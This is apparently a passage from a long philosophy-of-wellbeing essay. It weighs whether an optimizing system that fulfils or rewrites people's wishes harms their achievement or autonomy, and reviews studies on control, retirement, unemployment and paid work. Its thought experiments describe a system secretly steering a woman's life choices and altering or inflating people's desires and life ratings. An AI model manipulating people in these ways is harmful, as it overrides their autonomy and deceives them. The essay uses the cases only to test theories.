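In every version in the table, simple delivery is worse for Clara than writing, as long as she is genuinely attracted to writing. Only the version that counts her original desires also makes removing or replacing her wish as bad as ignoring it, and nobody has managed to state that version without serious problems. The optimizer could also strengthen Clara's wish to write and then let her write. If it raised the weight of her wish from 6 to 10, she would score 19 by writing. The desire theory does not favor passive people over active ones, but desires that a system can satisfy by itself are usually easier to satisfy.

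### Keller on goals and effort

Simon Keller's view does favor active people. He holds that reaching her goals is good for a person in one respect, whether or not the goals are sensible or moral. Portmore reports that, on Keller's view, it is better for her the more productive effort she puts in. If Clara only waits for the delivery she has come to want, the novel is a windfall rather than a goal she has reached, so replacing her wish does not give her what writing would have. Keller's view can therefore distinguish the two cases that tie at 15 under the simple desire theory.

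The view that effort matters has some intuitive support. Portmore describes three men who want equally badly to reach their goals. Abe believes he has to press a button on his TV remote once, Bert believes he has to press one for an hour a day for a year, and Carl believes he has to do the same as Bert with a stiffer button. Portmore thinks Carl has the most to gain from success because he has put in the most effort. The desire theory would rank their gains equally, since they want their goals equally. Some readers will feel that Carl mainly has more reason to be annoyed if he fails, which a hedonist can explain.

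Keller's principle also rewards effort that seems pointless. Portmore imagines choosing between reading the complete works of Hemingway and those of Tolstoy. He supposes that the two are equally long and equally rewarding, but that Hemingway's fill more volumes and so require more trips to the library. On Keller's view, Hemingway would be the better choice for that reason alone. It would also be better to do a page of easy sums by hand than with a calculator, even for someone who gains no extra enjoyment or skill. Neither task is difficult, so the value of difficulty cannot justify these results. Keller accepts that, as far as achievement is concerned, people do best with goals that they will reach and that demand as much effort as possible. An optimizer that followed this principle might give Clara a very long, very dull task that she was certain to finish.

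Portmore thinks the benefit depends on sacrifice. A person makes a sacrifice when she knowingly accepts something worse for herself to improve the chances of an end she wants, and success benefits her by making the sacrifice worthwhile. On this view, the extra trips to the library count only if she gave something up to make them. This is more plausible than counting effort, but it weakens the objection that optimizers deprive people of achievement. If the system made life so easy that nobody had to give anything up, there would be fewer sacrifices to make worthwhile, which is hard to see as a loss. Portmore also allows that events other than achievements can make a sacrifice worthwhile. If Clara had given up three years for a novel she could not finish, the system might make those years worthwhile by completing it.

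A more moderate case for activity starts from what people value. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley 2013) defends the view that it is good for a person to realize goals, activities and relationships with which she strongly and stably identifies, and that a life well lived must be active and engaged. If the system gave Clara a wish overnight, she would not yet stably identify with it. She could come to do so in time, but if Raibley is right about activity, a life of waiting for deliveries would still not be well lived.

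Heathwood would explain what is missing from such a life differently. He thinks that Rawls's man who wants only to count blades of grass, and spends his days doing so, is well off. If we find his life sad, it is because we also rank lives by their excellence, dignity and achievement, and want more than wellbeing for ourselves and the people we love. On this account, an optimizer could give Clara very high wellbeing and still leave her with a life we would not want for a friend. The skeptic would be right that achievement is not part of wellbeing, even though Clara's life would lack something valuable, as the objector claims.

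### Judging one's life as a whole

Some philosophers believe that wellbeing consists in life satisfaction, the overall judgment of one's life that social scientists ask for in surveys. On this *life-satisfaction theory*, a person who wants to do things for herself can be better off doing so even at the expense of her comfort. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant adapts the example of a painter who is poor, rejected and miserable. He could be happier as an accountant but judges that his life goes better as it is. A hedonist would tell him to change jobs, but on the life-satisfaction theory he is better off painting because he judges that he is.

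Philosophers usually treat the life satisfaction theory as separate, but Plant argues that it is the same as the global desire theory. A person who judges her whole life has to compare it with something, and Plant cannot see what this could be except how she wants her life to go overall. A distinction made by the philosopher Daniel Haybron seems to count against this view. Roughly, desire satisfaction involves actually getting what one wants, while life satisfaction involves thinking one is getting it. Plant replies that each theory can take either form. Heathwood has defended a desire theory on which believing one is getting what one wants is enough, and Sumner has defended a life satisfaction theory on which a judgment does not count if the person would change it on learning the truth.

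Plant is probably right that an informed judgment of this kind would often match a person's global desires, but it is less clear that the two must be identical. People can rate their lives by comparing them with their neighbors' or with what they think they deserve. A woman might give her life an 8 because she is grateful for it, while wishing that nearly all of it had gone differently. Plant can answer that her rating does not express what she really thinks of her life, but his claim would then be true partly because he has excluded the ratings that do not fit it.

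If the theories are the same, they share a weakness. When a person's own verdict decides how well her life is going, she can apparently make it go perfectly by deciding that it does. Plant calls this *automaximisation*, considers it absurd, and rejects the theory. An optimizer could use this weakness by persuading everyone to rate their lives a 10, without giving them anything they want, such as a novel.

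Sumner requires a person's judgment of her life to be informed and autonomous. An autonomous judgment is one she formed in the normal way and without manipulation, so a rating that the system had engineered would not count as a measure of Clara's wellbeing. But Plant points out that these conditions still allow her to decide, freely and with all the facts, that her life is going perfectly because two is a prime number. They also allow her to decide freely that she no longer cares who writes the books. Sumner's theory requires her to be autonomous in forming the judgment, but it does not require her to value doing things for herself.

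Plant also objects that animals cannot judge their lives as a whole, so on this theory nothing could be good or bad for a dog, not even being set on fire. Despite both objections, Plant thinks the survey answers contain information about wellbeing, whatever it turns out to be, because people apply their own standards and most theories broadly agree about which lives go well. The survey question also takes under 30 seconds to answer, while the Day Reconstruction Method, in which people divide up the previous day and rate how they felt during each part, takes about 40 minutes.

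## Whether autonomy matters beyond the feeling of control

Most people agree that autonomy matters, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* points out that it is not obvious why. Part of the difficulty is that the word covers having options, deciding among them and feeling in control, which do not always go together. A man whose wife always orders for him in restaurants has plenty of options but does not choose among them. A prisoner can decide how to spend her daily hour in the yard, though she has few options. A pedestrian who presses the button at a crossing may feel in control of lights that run on a timer.

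Skeptics can accept that autonomy is useful. People usually know their own tastes best, so they tend to get more of what they like when they choose for themselves. Most people also enjoy choosing and dislike taking orders. But skeptics think autonomy is valuable only as a means to good choices and a source of pleasant feelings, so a person who got both in some other way would lose nothing. Defenders of autonomy reply that deciding for oneself is good in itself.

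### Being part author of a life

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life, which he shapes through a series of decisions. He is only part author because nobody chooses their parents, their talents or the century they live in. Raz thinks autonomy requires the mental abilities to make and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to stay alive. The man can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear, but he has hardly any say in how his life goes. According to Mathison's *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018), Raz also holds that autonomy is valuable only if the available options are good.

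Comparing an autonomous person to an author helps explain what autonomy is, but a skeptic can still ask why being the author of her life benefits anyone. In "Why Value Autonomy?" (1987), Thomas Hurka thinks it is better to choose from ten options than to have only one, even if the person would do the same thing either way, because she then determines more facts about the world. Suppose Amina and Beth both become nurses and like the work equally. Amina could have taught or joined her brother's bakery, but nursing was the only job open to Beth. Amina's decision made her a nurse and also made it true that she is not a teacher or a baker. Beth isn't a teacher either, but not because she decided against it. On Hurka's account, Amina has exercised more agency than Beth.

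A shopper who chooses among sixty kinds of toothpaste also determines a lot of facts, but this hardly seems to do her much good. A defender of Hurka can say only options that differ in important ways count. We would then need to know which differences are important, and a skeptic will suspect they are the ones that affect how much people enjoy their lives.

Other arguments for autonomy rely on the exercise of reason. Mathison quotes Mill's claim that someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only "the ape-like" faculty of imitation. Mill allowed that such a person might be guided onto a good path, but asked what his "comparative worth as a human being" would then be. This is a surprising question from a hedonist, but Mill may have been thinking of what makes a person admirable, which Heathwood distinguishes from what makes her well off. A perfectionist such as Bradford would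 connect the two, but *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* objects that people, even slaves, can exercise their reason without having real choices. If reasoning is the good, someone could have it while another person made all her decisions.

### A woman whose choices are steered

Ordinary cases rarely show whether deciding matters in itself, because people who lose control of their lives usually also get worse results and feel frustrated. A better test keeps the results and the feelings the same. Suppose that when Maya moves to a new city at 25, a computer system has already planned her career, marriage and hobbies. The system never alters her desires or threatens her. It shows her a job advertisement on a day when she is restless, delays a train so that she meets a certain man, and holds back a rival offer for a week. Maya weighs her reasons every time and does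 what seems best to her. If she had been inclined to choose differently, the system would have found another way to change her mind. She never notices the interference.

Nora lives in another city. Her life contains the same events and feelings as Maya's, but her train was late because of a signal fault, and nobody planned anything. Both women would say they run their own lives.

| View | Whether Maya is worse off than Nora |
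|---|---|
| Hedonism | No, because they feel the same |
| Autonomy is good only as a means to good choices | No, because their jobs and marriages are equally good |
| Desire-satisfaction theory | Yes, if she wants to be in control in fact; no, if she wants only the results and the feeling |
| Raz's ideal, as an item on an objective list | Yes, because the system manipulates her |
| Hurka's account, as an item on an objective list | Probably, because the system settles which options she turns down |

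Many readers will feel that Maya lacks something, but it is hard to say what, since she makes decisions for her own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible and independent person who can speak for herself, from an ideal of being as authentic and free of manipulation as possible. Maya falls far short of the ideal, but everyone falls short of it to some degree, because parents and advertisers influence us all.

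Nora's life also depended on things outside her control, such as the signal fault, so Maya cannot be worse off simply because her choices had outside causes. For the same reason, Crisp's argument from determinism does not distinguish between the two women. The difference is that deciding differently would have changed Nora's life, whereas the system would have brought Maya back to its plan. An objector can reasonably say that this is what control is. A skeptic can answer that Nora never did decide differently, so her only advantage over Maya was a possibility she never used.

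Perhaps readers are reacting to a wrong done to Maya and mistaking it for a harm. Mathison explains much of people's repulsion at indoctrination this way. He holds that the way a person loses autonomy does not affect how much worse off they are, so an addict and a victim of manipulation who have equally little control are harmed equally. This gives us a reason to discount some of the horror we feel at Maya's case, though it does not show that she has lost nothing.

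Maya is also mistaken about something important in her own life. According to Mathison, Hurka considers false beliefs about one's own place in the world especially bad, so Maya may lack knowledge rather than autonomy. We could remove the mistake by telling her about the system, but she might then stop feeling in control, and the two women would no longer feel the same. Her case would be a better test if she carried on as cheerfully as before, though I suspect it would still be imperfect, because by carrying on she might be accepting the arrangement, which is itself a decision about how to live.

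Even if Maya has lost something, it may not be much. Mathison discusses Truman from the film *The Truman Show*, who lives happily in a town that is a television set full of actors. He also imagines John, whose parents force him to become a philosopher and who is as happy as if he had chosen it. Mathison assumes that autonomy is good in itself, yet he judges that Truman's life is still fairly valuable. In his view, a person without autonomy lacks a good but does not suffer a further evil. He also tries to imagine a life with no enjoyment, achievement or knowledge and vary only its autonomy, but he has no clear intuitions about it.

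Will Kymlicka's view seems much less favorable to a steered life. He holds that a person's life goes better only if she leads it from the inside, according to her own beliefs about value. Mathison replies that a patient still benefits from the right treatment when a doctor gives it without asking. Maya may satisfy Kymlicka's condition anyway, since she always acts on her own beliefs about value.

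### Control in nursing homes

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran a famous experiment on control in a Connecticut nursing home. Their paper, *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), suggested that residents were frail partly because they had almost no decisions to make. The home's administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, and let each of them choose a plant to look after and a night to watch a film. On another floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility, and nurses watered the plants.

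The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* lists 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%. Between the week before the talks and three weeks after them, average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the first floor, where residents received more responsibility, and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the other. The difference between these changes, about half a point, was statistically significant. But the first-floor residents were already happier at the start.

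Rodin and Langer went back 18 months later and reported that 7 of 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group. Hall recounts in *Hotels and houseplants* that they later corrected the test statistic for this difference from 3.14 to 1.73. If the talks had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. Hall concludes that there was no true effect on mortality, but a result that narrowly misses significance cannot show that. His more serious complaint is that the experimenters assigned whole floors to the two treatments, so one floor may have had fitter residents, more sunlight or kinder nurses.

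The correction has had little influence. Other scholars had cited the study 848 times and the correction six times, according to the psychologist James Coyne, whose observation McKnight's reported in *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?*. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* still says that Langer and Rodin's work demonstrated health benefits.

Richard Schulz's 1976 experiment is more useful here because it separated control from predictability. Students visited retirement home residents for two months. Some residents decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted, while others only learned the times in advance. A third group received random visits, and a fourth received none. The systematic review *Interventions targeting social isolation in older people* reports that the first two groups became happier, more hopeful and more active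 than the others, and did not differ significantly from each other. Predictability alone may therefore explain the benefits. But the study had only 40 participants, and the review rates it at high risk of bias, so it could easily have missed an extra benefit from control. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the residents two to three and a half years later, they found no lasting benefits, and those who had gained most had declined sharply after the visits stopped.

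Other experiments changed what residents were told at least as much as what they could do. In *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, an entry in the World Database of Happiness, the administrator of an Ohio home encouraged some residents to make their own decisions and put them in charge of a bird feeder, which meant telling the staff when the food ran low. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* compared two groups of 14 and found that a similar message, combined with real opportunities for control, improved residents' self-esteem and sense of competence.

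A plant or a bird feeder gives a person very little control over her life. If such small changes made residents much happier, the feeling of responsibility, along with the activity, probably explains most of the effect. Even a large, well-run experiment of this kind could not refute the skeptic, because the skeptic also expects control to make people happier and healthier. To find a benefit of autonomy beyond the feeling of control, researchers would need a measure of wellbeing other than feelings or health, and philosophers disagree about what that would be.

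### Paying to keep a decision

Economists have tested whether people value control by asking them to give up money for it. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had participants play a game in pairs, each with a principal and an agent. The principal could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or hand both decisions to the agent. More effort cost more but made success more likely. Principals stated the lowest effort from the agent at which they would hand over control. At that point, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive.

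Each of these alternatives amounted to a lottery with known prizes and chances. In a second part of the experiment, the principals priced the same lotteries with no decision right at stake. If they had cared only about money, they would have put the same price on the lottery they got by keeping control and the one they had required for giving it up. On average, they valued the latter 16.7% more. A principal whose own lottery was worth 100 points would thus keep control until the alternative was worth about 117.

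These results show that many people want control for more than the money it brings. Bartling and colleagues call this value intrinsic, but it need not be non-instrumental in the philosophers' sense. A principal might pay for control because she enjoys being in charge or expects to regret trusting someone else, and a hedonist would count both as effects on her feelings. She might also simply want to decide. On the desire-satisfaction theory, deciding then benefits her because she wants it, and her payment gives no reason to think that deciding would benefit someone who didn't care about it. Or she may want control because it is good for her in itself. Her willingness to pay is consistent with all three explanations.

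People also value control that doesn't improve their chances. In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), Langer found that office workers who had picked their own one-dollar lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while those who had simply received one wanted $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. The higher asking price is poor evidence that choosing a ticket was good for the first group, though they may have enjoyed their tickets more.

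An experiment could rule out pleasant feelings as the motive for wanting control. Researchers might ask people how much they would pay to avoid being in Maya's position if they would forget having paid and would feel in control either way. Anyone who paid would want actual control for herself. A desire theorist could still say that she benefits from control only because she wants it. The crucial case is therefore someone who does not want control at all, but her refusal to pay would not show that control is worthless to her.

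### Autonomy in different cultures

If only people in individualistic societies valued control, that would suggest they had learned to do so from those around them. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan that separated three possible motives for wanting control: independence from others, power over them, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries were willing to give something up for control, and self-reliance was the only significant motive in either. This fits Raz's image of authorship fairly well, since people seem to have wanted the outcome to depend on themselves more than to be free of others or to rule them. But two wealthy countries are a small sample of cultures, and the experiments again measured what people want.

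The 2018 meta-analysis *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, by Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda, combined 36 samples with 12,906 participants from the United States and East Asia. People who reported more autonomy also reported moderately higher wellbeing, and the strength of the link did not differ reliably between the two regions. These are correlations, so being happier may make people feel freer, rather than the other way round.

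Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,051 people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States about how autonomous they felt and how much they wanted autonomy. Those who felt more autonomous tended to report greater wellbeing, and this was about as true of people who had little desire for autonomy as of those who wanted it strongly. This counts against the view that autonomy helps people only by satisfying a desire for it. It doesn't count against hedonism, because the survey measured whether people felt free to choose what they did, and Maya would give the same answers as Nora.

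## How retirees and the unemployed fare without work

Many adults do most of their difficult work in a paid job, which also gives them decisions to make and people who rely on them. If achievement and autonomy contributed a great deal to how people feel about their lives, we would expect people to feel worse when they stop working. Unemployed people do feel worse, by more than their lost income can explain, but retired people generally don't. A skeptic can cite the retirees and an objector can cite the unemployed, so it matters why the two groups differ.

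### Using pension ages to isolate the effect of retiring

Retired Americans report less purpose in life than Americans who still work. Retirement may have reduced their sense of purpose, but people may also retire because their work has come to seem pointless. An illness or a death in the family can also lower people's sense of purpose and lead them to retire. Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021) tried to separate these possibilities in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, using the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running national survey of older Americans. Every four years, 8,113 people rated seven statements such as "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life".

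Americans can claim a reduced Social Security pension from age 62, and a full one from an age between 65 and 67 that depends on when they were born. The researchers used these ages in three steps:

Pension ages led people to retire. Turning 62 raised the probability of being retired by 17 percentage points, and reaching the full pension age raised it by another 10.

(2) They assumed that reaching these ages affects purpose only by leading people to retire. The government sets the ages, and neither illness nor bereavement changes when someone turns 62. Purpose tends to decline gradually in later life, but retirement is the only obvious reason for it to jump at that birthday.

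(3) They attributed any jump in purpose at the pension ages to the people who retired because of them.

Suppose that 100 people turn 62 and 17 of them retire as a result. The average sense of purpose among all 100 then rises by 0.05 standard deviations above its usual trend. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. About two thirds of people usually score within one standard deviation of the average.) If the birthday changed nothing else, those 17 people account for the whole rise, so their average gain is 0.05 divided by 0.17, or about 0.3. The actual calculation combined both pension ages and compared each person with herself in earlier surveys. It gave a very different answer from simpler methods:

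| Method | Effect of retirement on purpose, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing retired people with working people | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 |
| Comparing the same people before and after they retire | −0.08 | −0.12 to −0.04 |
| Using the pension ages | +0.32 | 0.07 to 0.57 |

Comparing people with themselves over time removes the influence of stable differences such as personality. But if a woman retires because her husband has fallen ill, this method still counts her loss of purpose as an effect of retirement. Using the pension ages avoids that mistake, though the estimate is much less precise and the true gain could be quite small.

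The gain was clearest in the first four years of retirement, at 0.37. For people retired for four to eight years, it was 0.20, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.55. The benefit may have faded, or the estimate may be too imprecise to detect it.

The method captures only people who retired because they reached a pension age. Those who did so at 62 were 44% less likely than the whole sample to have been highly satisfied with their jobs, 36% less likely to have a college degree and 48% less likely to have above-median earnings. Yemiscigil and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from poorer people leaving jobs they disliked. That is plausible, but these figures don't measure who gained the most from retiring at 62. A surgeon who loves her work and carries on until 75 has almost no influence on the estimate. The researchers also excluded anyone who reported being unemployed, disabled or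 out of the labor force in any survey, which left out many people whose careers had ended badly.

Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that people get their aims in life mainly from their jobs, since many of these workers apparently had stronger aims without one.

### Life satisfaction, health and memory

Gorry, Gorry and Slavov (2015), in *Does Retirement Improve Health and Life Satisfaction?*, applied a similar method to the same national survey. They studied people who had worked for at least 20 years, and used the ages at which employers' pensions begin as well as the Social Security ages. They also adjusted for government health insurance, which starts at 65 and could improve people's lives whether or not they retire.

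Retirement increased people's agreement that their lives were close to ideal, that their living conditions were excellent and that they were satisfied with their lives, by about half a standard deviation for each statement. The gains appeared within four years and were still there later. This is a large effect, but some of the apparent gain in life satisfaction may really be a gain in health or mood. The survey only began asking these questions in 2004, and the researchers estimated people's answers for earlier years from their health, symptoms of depression and other characteristics.

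Retirement had no clear effect on agreement with a fourth statement, "So far, I have gotten the important things I want in life." We would expect this if retirement makes daily life more pleasant without adding to what people have accomplished. It also suggests that people do not feel they lose their past achievements when they leave the job.

Other research finds smaller benefits or none. *Continuity in Well-Being in the Transition to Retirement*, a review of 32 studies that followed people from work into retirement, found that most retirees' wellbeing stayed about the same. Only two studies reported that retirement lowered wellbeing overall. By contrast, *Paradox of life after work*, a 2024 review, counted nine studies that linked retirement to lower life satisfaction, six that linked it to higher satisfaction and four that found no relationship. The American figures on sense of purpose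 show how a negative association can arise even if retirement helps people.

For *Retirement timing, living arrangements and mental health* (2026), Maddock, Simmons and colleagues followed 10,698 people in 20 countries, most of them European. Using official retirement ages, they estimated that retirement reduced depressive symptoms by 0.26 points on a 12-point scale. In a year-by-year analysis, symptoms fell slightly in the first two years after retirement and then rose. People who lived alone had more symptoms throughout, but retirement affected them no differently.

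*Retirement and grandchild care in China* (2025) reports that retirement makes people more depressed, but its estimate of about four standard deviations is far too large to believe. The official retirement ages, 60 for men and 55 for women, were only moderately good predictors of who had retired, and the researchers rely on the direction of the effect, not its size.

Retirement may also be dangerous for some men. In *The Mortality Effects of Retirement*, Fitzpatrick and Moore used exact dates of birth and death for the entire U.S. population and found that male mortality rises by 2% immediately after age 62, when about a third of Americans claim their pensions. Purdue University, where Moore teaches, reports that the increase for women was about 1%, no larger than the estimates at nearby ages. Before the 1960s, people could not claim at 62 and mortality did not rise at that age, so the birthday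 itself is unlikely to be the cause. Fitzpatrick and Moore connect the extra deaths to leaving work and to changes in how men live afterwards.

The 2% is an average over all men, including the many whose lives did not change at 62. If retirement is the cause, it must have raised the risk by considerably more than 2% for the men who retired. This is consistent with the evidence that most retirees are content, because a small number of men can drink more or move less while the rest enjoy themselves. But surveys of living retirees cannot detect this harm.

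The evidence on memory and reasoning is mixed too. Gorry and colleagues mention two earlier studies that used methods like theirs and linked retirement to cognitive decline, and two that found no significant effect. For *Retirement as risk or relief?* (2025), Hansson, Berg and colleagues surveyed people in Sweden born between 1949 and 1955 every year from 2015 to 2023 and gave them short tests. Those who retired at 61 did better afterwards at recognizing pictures and solving visual puzzles, while those who retired at 69 did worse at both. The changes were small, and a change in health could have caused both the retirement and the change in scores, because the researchers compared each person's scores over time without using pension ages to isolate the effect of retirement.

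A hedonist would regret a decline in memory only if it made life less enjoyable. An objective-list theorist who counts developing one's abilities as a good, or a perfectionist such as Bradford, could consider it a loss even for a retiree who was perfectly happy and never noticed it.

### Chosen and forced retirement

Averages also combine people who were eager to retire with people who were forced to. *Predictors of Retirement Voluntariness Using Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging Data* (MacLean, Wolfson and colleagues, 2024) found that 28% of 2,080 recent retirees considered their retirement involuntary. In the Swedish survey, about two thirds said they had chosen the timing completely freely, 28% said they had partly chosen it, and 6% said they had no choice.

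Hansson and colleagues treated retirement as three steps, from working, through two stages of partial retirement, to stopping completely. On average, life satisfaction rose by 0.04 standard deviations at each step, or about 0.12 in all. People who retired voluntarily became more satisfied whether they left at 61, 65 or 69. Those who retired involuntarily gained less, and at 69 they became more depressed, by 0.11 standard deviations at each step. Their quality of life also fell.

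Job satisfaction made a similar difference. People who had disliked their jobs became more satisfied with their lives after retiring, whatever their age. Those who had liked their jobs gained less, and if they worked until 69, retirement slightly increased their symptoms of depression and lowered their quality of life. An objector would expect this pattern, because satisfying jobs presumably offer more opportunities for achievement. But they also tend to offer better company and more respect, and we cannot tell from the survey which of these people missed. The review of 32 studies describes a related finding by Heybroek and colleagues in Australia, where one group of retirees had been very satisfied before they retired and became significantly less satisfied afterwards.

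The effect of being forced to retire is also hard to interpret, because poor health is a common reason for involuntary retirement. In Sweden, people who had no choice about retiring were already less satisfied and had more illnesses. Illness may explain some of the harm that seems to come from having no choice.

Being forced to keep working also seems to be bad. *Wellbeing and Retirement in Europe* (2025), a review, describes research by Sohier on people who extended their careers. Those who felt forced to had lower wellbeing while they continued working and were more satisfied once they retired. So having a say in when to stop may matter more to people than whether they work. This supports the claim that people want autonomy, or at least a feeling of control, but not the claim that they need the achievements a job provides.

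### Unemployment in Marienthal and Germany

Marienthal, an Austrian town that lost its industry in the depression of the 1930s, is the classic case of life without work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied its residents and described harms of unemployment beyond lost wages. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman who had lost her job at the factory and said that the day she went back would be the happiest of her life, not only because of the money: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive."

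Her remark resembles Nozick's idea that people want to actively live their lives. But she complained of being alone at home, and a factory job may have given her company and a reason to go out more than it gave her achievement. People in Marienthal also lost their wages and their work at the same time, so it is hard to separate the effects of poverty from those of having nothing to do.

German survey data allow a better comparison, because they include people who were already unemployed when they retired. These people don't give up a job, and their days hardly change, but they stop being unemployed. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used a national survey from 1984 to 2009 in which people rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 every year. It compared about 700 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring with about 2,100 who had been working.

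People who retired from work rated their lives 7.2 on average both before and after retiring. The average rating of unemployed people rose from 6.1 to 6.5 when they retired. Their incomes also rose by about 6%, which might explain a little of the increase. With changes in income, health and family circumstances taken into account, unemployed men still gained about 0.4 points more than similar men who retired from work. Among women with no earlier long spell of unemployment, there was almost no difference between those who retired from unemployment and those who retired from work.

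Hetschko and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in what other people expect. Society expects healthy people of working age to have jobs, so an unemployed man of 60 falls short of a standard that he probably accepts himself. Once he retires at 61, that standard no longer applies to him, even if he lives exactly as before. This explanation fits other research, which found that in Britain and several other countries the gap in life satisfaction between unemployed and employed people is smaller where unemployment is common, presumably because being out of work is less of a disgrace there.

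This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unemployed people are dissatisfied mainly because they have lost self-authored goods. A man who retires from unemployment achieves no more in his first week as a pensioner than in his last week as a job seeker. The freedom to choose cannot explain why he feels better either, because many of the Germans on means-tested benefits had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. In a later presentation of the research, Hetschko and colleagues reported that the gain was even larger among people who had not chosen to retire.

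However, retirement closed only about a third of the original one-point gap between the unemployed and the employed. The two groups also differed in health, education, income and home ownership. Once the researchers took such differences into account, they found no sign that long unemployment just before retirement left people less satisfied afterwards. If they are right, most of the remaining gap comes from these disadvantages, and little of it from having missed years of achievement.

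The desire-satisfaction theory offers a further explanation for the gain. An unemployed man usually wants a job, and that desire goes unsatisfied every day he is out of work. When he retires, he can give it up. Clara lost a desire too when the system removed her wish to write, and her score rose from 3 to 9 although she had produced nothing. In the pensioner's case, society rather than a machine has told him that he may stop wanting a job. For the theory, both cases raise the question of whether the person is really better off or has just lowered their standards.

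### Bad lives and good days

The German evidence concerns how people judge their lives, but their feelings during the day are less gloomy. In VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, Hetschko and colleagues describe an earlier study by Knabe and others, "Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day", which used the Day Reconstruction Method to measure how people had felt the previous day.

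Long-term unemployed people felt sadder than employed people when doing the same sort of thing. But they did not have to spend hours at work, which most people enjoy less than their free time. Suppose an employed woman spends eight hours at work, which she rates 4 out of 10, and eight hours at leisure, which she rates 7. Her average is 5.5. An unemployed woman who spends all sixteen hours at leisure and rates them 5.5 has the same average, though she enjoys her leisure less. Similarly, Knabe and his colleagues found that over a whole day, the unemployed had about as much positive and negative emotion as the employed, yet they rated their lives as a whole substantially lower.

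A hedonist, who counts only enjoyment and suffering, will conclude that the long-term unemployed are on average about as well off as people with jobs, at least on the days the study measured. A life-satisfaction theorist will conclude that they are worse off because they judge themselves to be. An objector may agree and argue that unemployed people can see that their lives lack something that does not affect how they feel. But the Germans who retired judged their lives more favourably without gaining what was supposedly missing, so their judgment seems to depend largely on the standard they applied.

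The result also poses problems for the skeptic. If enjoyment is all that matters, these unemployed people are mistaken to think that their lives are going badly, and the many employed people who dread losing their jobs are mistaken to dread it. The result is also an average for people who had been out of work for a long time, some of whom may have been much unhappier when they first lost their jobs and later got used to it.

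### Paid work compared with cash

To separate the effects of work from those of income, researchers would ideally give some people a job and others the same amount of money without one. Hussam and colleagues came close to this in camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees from Myanmar. Refugees cannot legally take jobs there, and few in the study had one. The average man spent two and a half hours a day doing nothing, and 78% of the participants qualified as depressed.

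The researchers randomly assigned 745 people, by neighborhood, to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group answered a short weekly survey for 50 taka (about $0.60), and the second did the same for 450 taka (about $5.30). The third worked about three days a week for 150 taka a day, earning roughly the same as the second. On each workday, people in this group walked around their neighborhood four times and marked on picture sheets what 15 of their neighbors were doing, which took about two and a half hours. The researchers told them that the information would help aid organizations provide better services.

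The main outcome was an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability. Work raised the index by 0.21 units compared with the first group. Cash raised it by only 0.06, which could have been due to chance. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed, reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. However, both cash and work raised life satisfaction significantly. This is the reverse of the German findings, in which unemployment lowered life satisfaction much more than daily mood.

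After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week at various wages. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. More than half preferred unpaid work to a short survey that paid 200 taka, about as much as the average participant had in savings. Nearly everyone who agreed to the extra week completed it, so their answers reflected a real willingness to work.

The experiment had no group with an unpaid hobby or a game, so we can't tell whether another way of passing the time would have helped as much. But Hussam and colleagues looked for evidence of several possible explanations in their data. Workers were in a worse mood the longer it had been since they last worked, which suggests that they benefited from doing the job and not just from having one. The researchers gave some workers a calendar showing all their working days in advance, but the added structure made no difference.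 People who had been more idle beforehand did not benefit more, and workers had only about half a conversation more per day than those who received cash.

The clearest difference was in how valuable people felt to their families. Participants imagined the family member who contributed most as a 10 and then rated themselves. Workers rated themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than people who received cash without working. The effect came almost entirely from men, whose ratings rose when they worked and fell when they received only cash. Women felt more valuable to their families in both cases. Men in this conservative community probably saw providing for the family as their role, and unearned income may have reminded them that they weren't fulfilling it.

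This is the best evidence against the view that money can replace work, but it gives limited support to the premise that achievement is good in itself. Counting neighbors is not very difficult, and after two weeks the workers rarely made mistakes, so on Bradford's account most of them were not achieving much. They mainly gained a better mood and a greater sense of their own worth, which a hedonist can count as benefits without supposing that the work had any further value. The refugees had also fled mass killings and had hardly anything else to do, so the same results may not hold for people with safe homes, good health and many ways to spend their free time.

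### Explaining the contrast

Income accounts for some of the difference between retirees and the unemployed, since most retirees have pensions. But studies of unemployment regularly find that life satisfaction drops more than lost income would explain, and the small cash payments helped the refugees much less than work did. Those payments lasted only eight weeks, though, and lottery winners and people with a guaranteed basic income provide a better test of the effect of money alone.

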